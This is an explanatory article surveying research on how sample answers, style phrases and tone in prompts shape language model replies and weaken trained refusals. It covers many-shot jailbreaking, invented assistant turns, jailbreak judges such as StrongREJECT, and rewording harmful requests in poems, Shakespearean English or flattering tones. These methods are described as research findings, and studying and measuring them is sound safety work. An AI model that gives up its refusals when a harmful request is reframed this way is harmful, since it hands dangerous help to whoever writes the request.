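# How sample answers in a prompt shape a language model's tone, detail and refusals

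## What is a demonstration, and which safeguards can it affect?

A demonstration is a question and sample answer included in a language model's prompt as an example for the model to follow. For instance, a company that wants its support assistant to reply in two polite sentences can describe that style in an instruction, or it can include three old questions with replies in that style. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, examples are among the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of the model's output. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of demonstrations, while a many-shot prompt contains dozens to hundreds.

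Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a prompt full of sample answers to such requests can make a refusal less likely, because a model tends to follow the examples it is given. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed this on the leading models of the time, and the effect grew with the number of demonstrations.

### How a demonstration enters a prompt

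A language model continues text. Microsoft points out in its documentation that a model answers a question because an answer is the most likely text to follow, not because it has a separate mechanism for answering questions. Chat services produce a conversation by dividing the prompt into turns and giving each turn a role. The system turn holds the application developer's standing instructions (OpenAI calls these the "developer message"). The user turn holds what a person typed, and the assistant turn holds what the model wrote. Special markers, whose meaning the model learned in training, separate the turns.

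The roles differ in authority. OpenAI gives developer messages priority over user messages, and compares the two to a function and its arguments. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trace such differences to training. During training, system text never contains harmful instructions, and the model learns to obey it. User text comes from outside and may contain anything, including typos, insults and harmful requests. Assistant text is usually the model's own, and in it the model follows instructions while staying within its limits.

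A demonstration can appear in this structure in two ways. The first is as pasted text. OpenAI's documentation gives the harmless example of a developer message with three short product reviews, each followed by the label "Positive", "Neutral" or "Negative". Anthropic advises developers to wrap such examples in tags so the model can distinguish them from instructions.

The second way is to write the demonstration as if it were an earlier turn in the conversation. Anthropic's programming interface keeps no memory between requests by default, so the developer resends the whole conversation each time. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. An invented exchange has the same form as a real one. Newer Claude models reject a prefill, which is the opening of a reply that a developer writes for the model to continue, but they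 still accept developer-written assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

Ordinary chat applications are more restrictive. Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history. A user can still paste text that looks like a dialogue into a single message, so one defence strips dialogue markers from pasted text.

### Learning from the prompt

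Suppose a prompt lists "cheese: fromage", "bread: pain" and "apple: pomme", and ends with "milk:". A capable model writes "lait". It picks up the task from the three word pairs, without any instruction to translate or mention of French. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the pairs have no effect on a new prompt that leaves them out.

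The pattern usually contains more than its author intended. The three French words above are also lower-case and have no article or comment, and a model that continues the list will tend to copy those features too. Anthropic's guide recommends varied examples because a model can otherwise pick up patterns that the developer never intended.

### What safety training does to refusals

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and at that point it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Safety training is the later fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and it can have several stages.

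In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies in example conversations, including some refusals. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse reply to the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. Developers combine these stages differently, which can affect how a model responds to demonstrations. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) compared saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and found that it reacted differently to harmless sample answers after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO.

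All of these stages adjust probabilities, so a well-trained model is very likely, but not certain, to refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this without any demonstrations. The study gave Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one reply per request, none of the three automated judges found a harmful answer. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary setting for randomness, the strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Some of the other replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request, so part of the rise may come from judges misclassifying sampling noise as harmful answers.

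The arithmetic behind such a rise is simple. If every reply has the same independent probability *p* of being a failure, the probability of at least one failure in *K* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each reply has a 1% chance of failing (*p* = 1%), the chance of at least one failure in ninety replies is about 60%. The formula is only an illustration and cannot predict the result for a particular model, because real requests differ in difficulty.

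Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak as a method of obtaining responses that a model would otherwise refuse. Demonstrations can serve as a jailbreak because they act on the same probabilities that safety training adjusted, so they can weaken the model's own trained refusal. A provider may also run separate filters, which read the prompt or the reply and can block either. In-context learning in the main model does not alter these filters, although they can have weaknesses of their own. Nguyen and colleagues, Dai and Patel, and Ackerman and Panickssery all worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. Their results therefore apply to trained refusal, and a finished product with filters may be harder to jailbreak.

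### Framing and compliance

A demonstration might show someone asking how often to water a cactus and getting three breezy sentences that end with a joke. This example contains both a framing, meaning the answer's tone, format, length and level of detail as distinct from its subject, and the fact that the assistant complied with the request.

Style imitation and weakened refusals are easy to confuse in an experiment, because a sample answer that complies with a harmful request also has a tone and a length. Dai and Patel separated them by putting fixed strings of text in front of the sample answers and measuring separately whether the model copied the string and whether it complied with a harmful request. Some models copied the string while refusing, and others complied without copying it. Evidence that a model imitates style is therefore poor evidence about its safety unless researchers measured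 both. The style of the request itself, such as a harmful question written as a poem, is a separate matter because it involves no sample answer.

Dai and Patel also distinguish demonstrations by their content. A benign compliance demonstration is a harmless request followed by a helpful answer, like the one about the cactus. A harmful compliance demonstration is a harmful request followed by an answer that does not refuse. Both show an assistant complying, but whether a model treats them as the same kind of evidence has to be tested. Anil and colleagues also used samples that fit neither category, pairing harmless questions with insulting answers.

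### How researchers measure the effect

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. Dai and Patel computed it over 1,404 harmful requests, running each with two random draws of demonstrations. They used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that draw an answer a judge labels unsafe, which makes it stricter than the compliance rate. Studies often allow several attempts per request and count a success if any attempt succeeds, so the rate rises with the number of attempts even when the attack is no better. Authors also use the term loosely. Anil and colleagues report percentages of harmful responses, but they used a refusal classifier to identify them, so their figures are closer to compliance rates.

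Negative log-likelihood needs no judge. The researcher fixes a particular harmful answer in advance, reads off the probability that the model gives to it after a certain prompt, and takes minus the logarithm. Lower values mean a likelier answer. Written out for *n* demonstrations, with questions *q* and answers *a*, the quantity is

−log P(*a\** | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *qₙ*, *aₙ*, *q\**)

where *q\** is the test question and *a\** the fixed harmful answer; the researcher averages over many such pairs. Its great advantage is sensitivity. If demonstrations raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the value falls from about 13.8 to 9.2 (in natural logarithms), while a hundred sampled replies would almost certainly show nothing. The drawback is that the number concerns one fixed text. A model may be unlikely to produce that wording and quite likely to produce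 another answer just as harmful, so Ackerman and Panickssery treat the measure as a proxy and also have other models judge real replies. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which Google DeepMind's models did not offer when Anil and colleagues ran their tests.

### Why "did not refuse" is a weak result

Researchers can rarely read thousands of replies by hand, so they rely on automated judges to measure the compliance rate and the attack success rate. The crudest judge searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. Moderation classifiers look for toxic language, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. More recent judges are language models, either specially trained for the task or general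 models given written scoring instructions.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge of the last kind around a simple observation. A model gives useful harmful information only if it is both willing and able to. Their score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1 and the score to zero. Otherwise the score is the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is. An evasive or garbled reply therefore scores close to zero even without a refusal.

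Souly and colleagues had five labellers rate 1,361 replies to check the judges against people. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the search for refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 higher on average than the labellers did, and the new judge scored them 0.01 higher. The search's ranking of 17 jailbreak methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so the methods it ranked highest tended to be those that people rated lowest. Part of the reason, the team found, is that the prompts that got past a model's refusals also tended to make its answers less competent.

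Nguyen and colleagues compared judges on 50 harmful requests, and one of their eight attacks consisted of twenty harmful compliance demonstrations. These are the success rates on Vicuna-7B, another small open model:

| Prompt | No refusal phrase found | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Request after twenty harmful compliance demonstrations | 40% | 4% | 44% |
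| Request in a less common language, best of four | 100% | 80% | 6% |

The bottom row has the starkest result. On inspection, 31 of the 50 final replies had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The middle row is more relevant to demonstrations, but the three judges disagreed about it. The demonstrations added ten percentage points according to one judge, nothing according to another and twenty according to the third. Ten points here means five requests, and the authors claim no statistical significance. The row also shows why a baseline is needed, since a reader who saw only the 40% would not know that this model failed to refuse 30% of the requests without demonstrations.

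Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. Mu tested six judges against human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each, agreed with people on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. Each set comes from a paper that introduced one of the six judges, and one of those papers introduced JADES, so its results may be somewhat inflated. A judge's overall success rate can also hide its errors. In 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, people found 73 successful jailbreaks (22%). Mu's percentages imply that a weaker judge, from the JailbreakBench benchmark, flagged about 85 (26%), about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real ones. The two rates are close only because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

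## What does a model copy from a sample answer?

When the advice in a sample answer doesn't apply to a new question, a model still tends to copy the answer's length, tone and structure. For example, a prompt might include a sample answer to "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" and then ask about a burnt saucepan. If the sample is "Freeze it, scrape it off, then iron the spot through paper," the model will tend to reply in one line. If the sample sympathizes about the tablecloth, gives the same method in numbered steps, explains why cold wax comes away cleanly and ends with good wishes for the next dinner party, the model will tend to sympathize about the saucepan, number the steps and sign off cheerfully.

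### Three samples that made a raw model answer like an assistant

The effect is clearest in base models, which are trained to predict text but not fine-tuned for conversation. Given a question, a base model may repeat it or add more questions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to get assistant-like replies from these models through the prompt alone. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), puts the same 671 words before every question, made up of a system prompt and three sample questions with answers. The team rewrote the answers in one style, with a friendly opening that addresses the question, a numbered list with details where it suits the question, and a short closing paragraph.

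They had some reason to expect this to work. They had taken replies from a fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and checked which token (a word or piece of a word) the untuned version of the same model would have chosen at each position. Over 1,000 examples, the untuned model's first choice matched the fine-tuned model's token at 77.7% of positions, and that token was among its top three choices at 92.2%. The disagreements came mostly early in a reply, and often on words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Fine-tuning seemed to have changed the manner of the replies more than the knowledge in them. The comparison makes the untuned model look slightly better than it is, because at each position it was continuing an answer that the fine-tuned model had already begun well.

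To test URIAL, the team used 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary ones for quality, and ChatGPT graded the replies to 200 harmful or provocative ones for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Model and prompt | Overall | Depth | Safety | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no demonstrations | 2.90 | 2.69 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Untuned, plain demonstrations | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.97 | 87 |
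| Untuned, demonstrations similar to the question | 3.72 | 3.62 | 2.17 | 157 |
| Untuned, URIAL with three demonstrations | 4.33 | 3.88 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Untuned, URIAL with eight demonstrations | 4.37 | 3.68 | 4.97 | 179 |
| Fine-tuned chat version | 4.47 | 3.91 | 5.00 | 247 |

With the plain demonstrations, whose answers read like "Solar energy, wind energy, …", replies shrank to about half their former length. Replies with the restyled demonstrations were more than twice as long as those and scored much higher for depth. The subject of the demonstrations seemed to matter little, since another model, Mistral-7B, went from 4.63 to 4.64 overall when the team gave it a different set of three. Mistral-7B with URIAL also outscored its fine-tuned version, which got 4.44.

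The comparison with plain demonstrations doesn't isolate style, however, because URIAL also adds a system prompt that asks for well-structured, detailed, engaging and safe answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the two parts separately in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, using 200 of the same instructions. With neither part, untuned Llama-2-70B wrote 94 words on average and scored 2.09 for depth. With the system prompt alone, it wrote 94 words and scored 2.66. With the three demonstrations alone, it wrote 172 words and scored 4.30. For this model, showing a detailed answer worked far better than asking for one, though a fine-tuned model would presumably respond more to the instruction.

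URIAL did less well as a substitute for fine-tuning in later tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with the fine-tuned versions from the same makers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations on which a judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10. The base models with URIAL had lower average scores across the two turns in all nine comparisons. The gap was small for Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20) and large for GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99).

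They also found that part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its samples. Lin and colleagues had set the model to pick the most likely token at every step and had penalized repetition. With those settings and no demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.2 already scored 6.61 on the first turn, and URIAL raised that only to 7.00. The samples do improve a base model's answers, but the early comparisons made the improvement look larger than it was.

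Models prompted with URIAL replied poorly to follow-up questions, which may be because they copied its demonstrations, which are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the samples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68.

### The one refusal among the samples

One of URIAL's three demonstrations concerns safety. A user asks how to hurt a friend who has stolen money. The sample answer expresses sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft. This one example may not explain the jump in safety in the table above, from 1.97 to 4.29.

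The results for Llama-2-7B fit this explanation, but those for Llama-2-70B don't. When Lin and colleagues increased the demonstrations from three to eight, one of the new ones was another about safety, and Llama-2-7B's safety score rose to 4.97 while its helpfulness score fell from 4.22 to 4.08. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with no system prompt or demonstrations. It scored 4.88 with the system prompt and a single demonstration, which was about renewable energy and contained no refusal. The system prompt states that the model may decline controversial topics, and that was apparently enough to raise the larger model's safety score without a sample refusal.

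Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's system prompt and its three questions but had GPT-4 write new answers. They then ran untuned Llama-2 models of three sizes with each set of answers.

| Llama-2 model | Safety, original answers | Safety, GPT-4's answers | Words per reply, original answers | Words per reply, GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.97 | 3.50 | 212 | 406 |
| 13B | 4.95 | 3.84 | 224 | 284 |
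| 70B | 5.00 | 4.92 | 175 | 188 |

The new answers were not unsafe. GPT-4's reply to the angry user calls revenge unhealthy and recommends a calm conversation, but it never explicitly refuses to help. The team suspected that this omission had lowered the safety scores, so they added one line of explicit refusal to that reply and ran the test again. Safety on the 100 harmful requests rose to 3.88 for the 7B model, recovering about a quarter of its loss, and to 4.36 for the 13B model, recovering nearly half. Most of the 7B model's loss remains unexplained, and other differences between the two sets of answers, including length and tone, could account for it.

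Quality changed much less than safety. The 13B model's score rose for depth (3.92 to 4.14) and fell for factual accuracy (4.36 to 4.13), while the 7B model's fell on four of the five quality measures. Puzzlingly, the 7B model's replies grew by almost 200 words, although GPT-4's answers made the whole prompt only about 100 words longer, or about 35 words per sample. The 7B model's clarity score also fell, so some of the extra text may be rambling. Reply length changes in the same direction as sample length, but not necessarily by the same amount.

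None of these models had safety training, so the drop in safety means that one set of samples was less effective than the other at teaching them how to refuse. Testing whether framing can weaken a refusal that a model learned in training would require fine-tuned models.

### A detailed sample doesn't supply missing knowledge

If good samples produce longer and deeper replies, they might seem to make the model more capable. A better reply could mean that the model learned something from the samples, or that the samples led it to use knowledge it already had. It is hard to tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows exactly what its training text contained.

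Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, avoided the problem by limiting the training text. They filtered a large collection of web pages down to what American children learn up to fifth grade, at about age eleven, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it from scratch. Gaps in the model's knowledge are easy to find. When asked what Schrödinger's cat is, for example, it replies that it "is a cat with two faces".

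The team then tested a fine-tuned version of the model on school mathematics problems, some within the fifth-grade limit and some beyond it. Each prompt contained three demonstrations. Their questions were the same in every condition, and only the style of the solutions changed: full sentences, bare equations, or the final answer with no working.

| Demonstrations | Correct, up to grade 5 | Correct, beyond grade 5 | Characters per reply |
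|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 |
| Solutions in prose | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 |
| Final answer only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 |

The paper describes the figures 374, 99 and 41 in the last column once as the length of the demonstrations and once as the length of the model's output. They are almost certainly output lengths, because the column also has an entry for the run without demonstrations, and because the printed samples are shorter than the figures suggest, at about 190 characters for the prose solution and 11 for the bare answer. The average length of the demonstrations is therefore unclear, but terse samples clearly drew terse replies.

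No style of sample answer improved accuracy on problems beyond fifth grade. Well-written solutions raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but only on problems within the model's range. Replacing the samples with step-by-step explanations of the method changed neither the replies nor the scores.

Samples that gave only the final answer cut the model's accuracy on problems within its range from 34.0% without any help to 9.2%. A likely reason is that the model needs to write out the steps to reach the answer, and it stopped doing so because the samples had none. The same model solved more than a third of these problems when the samples showed their working, so it still had the ability. A developer who uses answer-only samples to get short replies from a small model may also get more wrong answers.

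Li and colleagues note that in-context learning may be weaker in a model the size of the one tested than in the largest models. The model also may never have seen a worked solution to a harder problem, because the hand-written samples cover 43 elementary-school standards, according to the detailed description. The result is good evidence that careful style can't replace knowledge, but weaker evidence on whether a large model could learn a new method from samples that contain it.

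A model that copies the numbered steps and confident tone of an expert sample answer will sound more expert regardless of how much it knows, so people who judge answers by their style may overrate it. Scoring systems such as StrongREJECT, which rate how specific and convincing a reply is, could in principle give credit for framing that the model copied from its prompt.

Framing can also distort a measurement in the other direction. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Huang and colleagues found that untuned Llama-2-70B scored 42.2 with the bare question and 34.3 with the URIAL prompt. They interpreted the drop as a partial loss of access to knowledge, but some of it may come from the scoring, which checks for the correct answer in the first sentence of the reply. URIAL's samples open with a greeting, so the model may have put some correct answers in the second sentence.

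### Does the sample answer have to be correct?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, randomly assigned the labels in sample answers and found that accuracy fell only marginally on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The equivalent change to OpenAI's prompt of labelled product reviews would be to label the sample reviews at random, so that many of the labels were wrong, before asking the model to label a new review.

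They then varied other parts of the demonstrations to find out what the model was using. Three features of the samples mattered: they showed the set of possible labels, their input texts were of the same kind as the test inputs, and they kept the format of an input followed by a label. The format helped even when the samples gave no hint of the real labels, since random English words in the label position worked significantly better than no labels.

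The model could probably distinguish praise from complaint before it received the prompt. The samples seem to have indicated the task and the form of the answer, and wrong labels do this nearly as well as correct ones. The LittleLearner result is consistent with this explanation, since those samples also drew on abilities the model already had.

The finding about labels may not hold for longer answers, because a one-word label has hardly any style and a wrong label is a much smaller fault than a paragraph that answers a different question. Lin and colleagues nevertheless cited it as evidence that in-context learning depends mainly on the style and format of demonstrations and much less on whether they are true. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with open-ended answers, using URIAL's three demonstrations and scoring the first turn of MT-Bench.

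Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 with no demonstrations and 6.99 with three correct ones. When the researchers moved each of the three answers to the next question, the score dropped to 5.04. When they instead used answers to other questions in the same category, such as coding, the style suited the question but the content did not, and the model scored 6.24. With answers from a different category, the style was wrong too, and it scored 4.13. Llama-3.1-8B's scores followed the same order, from 6.95 with the correct answers down to 3.73 with answers from another category.

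So correct answers matter for open-ended tasks. Samples with the right style but the wrong content gave neither model a real advantage over having no samples. One plausible explanation for the contrast with labels is that the model also copies the mismatch between question and answer, and so replies to something other than the question. The results don't overturn Min and colleagues' findings on classification, because this experiment didn't test labels.

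Zhao and colleagues also conclude that correct style is especially important, but their evidence for this is less clear. An answer from another category has the wrong subject as well as the wrong style, so the low score could come from either. With six demonstrations, the order changed for one model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.36 with answers from another category and 2.13 when the correct answers were paired with the wrong questions.

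In one variant of the same experiment, the researchers deleted the sample questions and left only the answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2 then scored 6.94 and Llama-3.1-8B 6.83, almost as high as with complete demonstrations. When they kept the questions and deleted the answers, both models did worse than with an empty prompt. With three samples, nearly all the benefit came from showing the model what good answers look like. With six, keeping the questions with the answers made more difference, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with complete demonstrations against 6.98 with answers alone. Adding more good samples raised the scores until they levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 samples.

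### Where the demonstrations stand in the prompt

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, measured how much the position of demonstrations in a prompt matters. For each task, they moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. In the last position, the demonstrations come after the question that the model has to answer. The study covered ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and eight tasks, including news classification, arithmetic and summarization.

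Sample answers usually worked best when placed early in the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, putting them at the start of the system prompt raised accuracy by 18 points over a prompt with no samples. Samples placed after the question did worst on average and made the answers least stable. In the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, moving the samples changed up to 45.5% of its answers on a news classification task. Larger models generally changed fewer answers, though on arithmetic even the largest changed more than half.

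The best place for the samples also depends on the model. On grade-school arithmetic, moving the samples from the start of the system prompt to the end of the user's message cut Llama-3-3B's share of improved answers from 42% to 11%. The same move raised Llama-3-70B's share from 21.5% to 88%.

Cobbina and Zhou give the largest swing in accuracy as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so the size of the largest effect is uncertain. They counted a summary as changed when its word overlap with a reference text moved by more than 0.05. This is a low threshold, so change rates near 100% are less dramatic than they sound. They measured correctness and changed answers but not tone or length, so the experiment can't show whether a model copies framing more faithfully from one part of the prompt than from another, though this is quite possible.

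## Can tone or style alone weaken a refusal?

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request can answer the same request when its tone or format changes. Experiments on dozens of models support this, although the effect is uneven and some published figures probably overstate it. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether the tone or format of a sample answer, rather than of the request, can weaken a trained refusal.

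### The same request with and without its style phrase

People often specify the form of the reply they want. "Create a list of healthy snacks" combines a style phrase ("create a list of") with a core intent ("healthy snacks"). Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *When Style Breaks Safety* that harmful requests in safety benchmarks usually have the same two parts, and tested whether the style phrase makes a model more likely to comply.

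The researchers took requests from seven benchmarks and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to cut each one down to its core intent, using only words from the original. They checked the results with a second model, which tests whether one text follows from another, and read 100 of them themselves. They discarded the 4% of requests that GPT-4o had left unchanged, which left 2,134, each in a full and a shortened version. They gave both versions to 36 safety-trained models from seven families and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

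In 32 of the 36 models, the attack success rate was higher for the full request than for the shortened one. Mistral's models showed the largest rise, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT (represented only by GPT-4o mini). Llama and Gemma models showed smaller rises, and in some cases the full request succeeded less often than the shortened one. On two of the benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and the medical MedSafetyBench, the rate rose in 34 of the 36 models.

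The choice of judge matters less here than in some other jailbreak research. The team repeated the evaluation with two models built to detect unsafe content, and the pattern hardly changed. Both models agreed well with GPT-4o, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.77 and 0.86 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Xiao and colleagues call the rise "ASR inflation" (ASR stands for attack success rate) and argue that benchmarks report inflated rates because they mix the effect of style with that of harmful intent. But people normally ask for things in full sentences, so the higher rate may be more realistic than the rate for the shortened version, even though the word "inflation" implies the opposite.

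### Does removing the style also remove the request?

Someone who types only "healthy snacks" hasn't really asked for anything. A model might define the term, make general remarks or ask what the person wants. If the subject is harmful, any of these replies could still be harmless, and a judge would then label it safe even though the model didn't refuse. The full request would then have a higher success rate simply because it states what the person wants.

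This objection is hard to dismiss because the extraction often removed more than style. It turned questions beginning "How can I" into bare commands, and it removed a demand for detailed instructions and a condition about the available equipment from one request. An answer to the shortened version could easily be vaguer, and so less likely to count as harmful. But many shortened versions kept a verb and still read as instructions. At least some of the differences also involve real refusals, since Xiao and colleagues describe a Mistral model that refused a bare harmful phrase but complied when the request asked for a list.

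The team ran a smaller controlled test that partly answers this question. They selected 50 harmful intents by hand and added six artificial style phrases to each, one at a time. The phrases asked for a list, a poem, a news story, a legal document, computer code or a reply in Shakespearean English. They compared each version with the intent alone, again on all 36 models.

The average attack success rate rose for all six styles, by 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for news stories, 10.2 for poems, 5.1 for legal documents, 3.5 for code and 1.5 for lists. Shakespearean English raised the rate in 31 models, while legal wording raised it in 16, fewer than half of the models tested. With 50 intents, the average rise for lists is less than one extra harmful answer per model.

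The test still used the bare intent as its baseline, so its design doesn't rule out the objection that the act of asking, rather than the style, caused the effect. But asking for a list turns a noun phrase into a request just as well as asking for a poem does, and it barely changed the rate. If some of the 50 intents already read as commands, the objection doesn't apply to them. Either way, the act of asking can't explain most of the effect of Shakespearean English.

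This supports the claim that some styles weaken refusals, but suggests that the most ordinary style phrases have little effect by themselves. Much of the effect in the large benchmark comparison could still come from lost requests and lost detail. A plain question with the same content and no particular style would be a cleaner baseline, but neither comparison used one.

### Attention and familiar phrases

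An irrelevant phrase might affect a model by drawing its attention away from the harmful part of the prompt. Attention here refers to weights that a language model computes as it processes text, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. For every model except GPT-4o mini, Xiao and colleagues averaged these weights over the whole model and subtracted the average for the core intent from the average for the style phrase.

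Models with a larger difference also tended to show a larger rise in attack success. The Spearman rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.456. This moderate correlation doesn't establish a cause. The 35 models come from only six families, and Mistral's models were generally high on both measures, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between developers. Xiao and colleagues mention the long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does.

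The correlation also disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks, XSTest and MedSafetyBench. The requests in XSTest are so blatant that models almost never complied, which left little variation to explain. On MedSafetyBench, nearly every model showed a rise. Longer and more complex style phrases went with slightly larger rises (correlations of 0.129 and 0.078). Among these models, neither size nor release date was significantly related to the effect.

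Training data may also explain why style phrases weaken refusals. A model that has seen thousands of harmless requests beginning "create a list of" may come to treat the phrase as a sign that a request is harmless. Because the instruction-tuning data for the OLMo models is public, the researchers could count how often pairs of neighbouring words from the style phrases occurred in it. Pairs from requests where the style phrase had raised attack success were significantly more common in the data than pairs from requests where the attack still failed.

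The controlled test fits this explanation poorly. Lists, a very common format in ordinary requests, had the smallest effect, while Shakespearean English, which is presumably rare, had the largest. A familiar phrase may make a request look harmless, while unfamiliar language may have a separate effect because it falls outside the examples from which the model learned to refuse. The team didn't test the second possibility.

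### Training on a style weakens refusals in that style

Fine-tuning experiments give stronger evidence because researchers can control what the model sees. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals and that the choice of examples matters (summarized in *Safety Offset Learning*, 2026). Xiao and colleagues tested whether this effect depends on style.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers. In different versions of the data, the instructions asked for lists or poems, kept their original mix of styles, or had no style phrase. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the team removed any that touched on safety. They then tested each model on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in each of the styles.

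All of the fine-tuning raised the attack success rate. The increase was largest when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data, so a model trained on poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. Training on lists raised the rate most overall and also raised it for requests in other styles, while training on the original mixture raised it least. Adding instructions that had no style phrase to the training data largely prevented the increase. Whether the style phrase came at the start or the end of the instruction made little difference.

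A further check suggests that the model learned something about lists rather than a particular string of words. After training on list requests, it also became more vulnerable to harmful list requests that were worded differently. The effect was much weaker when the training and test instructions merely began with "Create". This result is also relevant to the earlier objection, because "Create" also asks for something but doesn't specify a style.

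In a larger experiment, the researchers trained three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate changed on harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Training and test style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
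| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

The rate rose in 17 of the 18 cases, but the table alone doesn't show how much of each rise was specific to the style. In additional results for Llama-3.1-8B, training on news stories raised the attack success rate by 34.2 points on harmful requests for news stories, but by only 0.8 points on the harmful requests in their original wording. This is good evidence of a style-specific weakness. Training on legal documents raised the rate by 52.3 points on the original wording, almost as much as on legal requests, so it seems to have weakened refusals generally, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

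Xiao and colleagues used the style-specific effect to design SafeStyle, a training defence that adds a few refusals in the same style as the rest of the data.

### One request in eleven tones

The style phrases in these experiments mostly specify the form of the reply. In a second study, *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested tone, or how the person asking comes across. They rewrote 512 harmful requests from three collections (HarmBench, JailbreakHub and MultiJail) in eleven tones, including polite, curious, fearful, sad, flattering and threatening. They tested 16 models, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was unethical.

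Some of the reported rises are enormous. These are results for requests that GPT-4.1 had rewritten:

| Model | Collection | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | HarmBench | 10.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | HarmBench | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | HarmBench | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4 | HarmBench | 14.0% | 28.5% |
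| Grok 4 | MultiJail | 9.6% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | JailbreakHub | 9.0% | 9.6% |

Llama-3.2-3B on HarmBench had the largest rise in the study, at 57.5 points. xAI's Grok 4 hardly changed on JailbreakHub, but its rate roughly quadrupled on MultiJail, so a near-zero change on one collection is weak evidence that a model resists changes of tone. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached almost the same rate as the 3-billion-parameter one, while the rate for Phi-4-mini, a small model, stayed as low as that of the largest Qwen.

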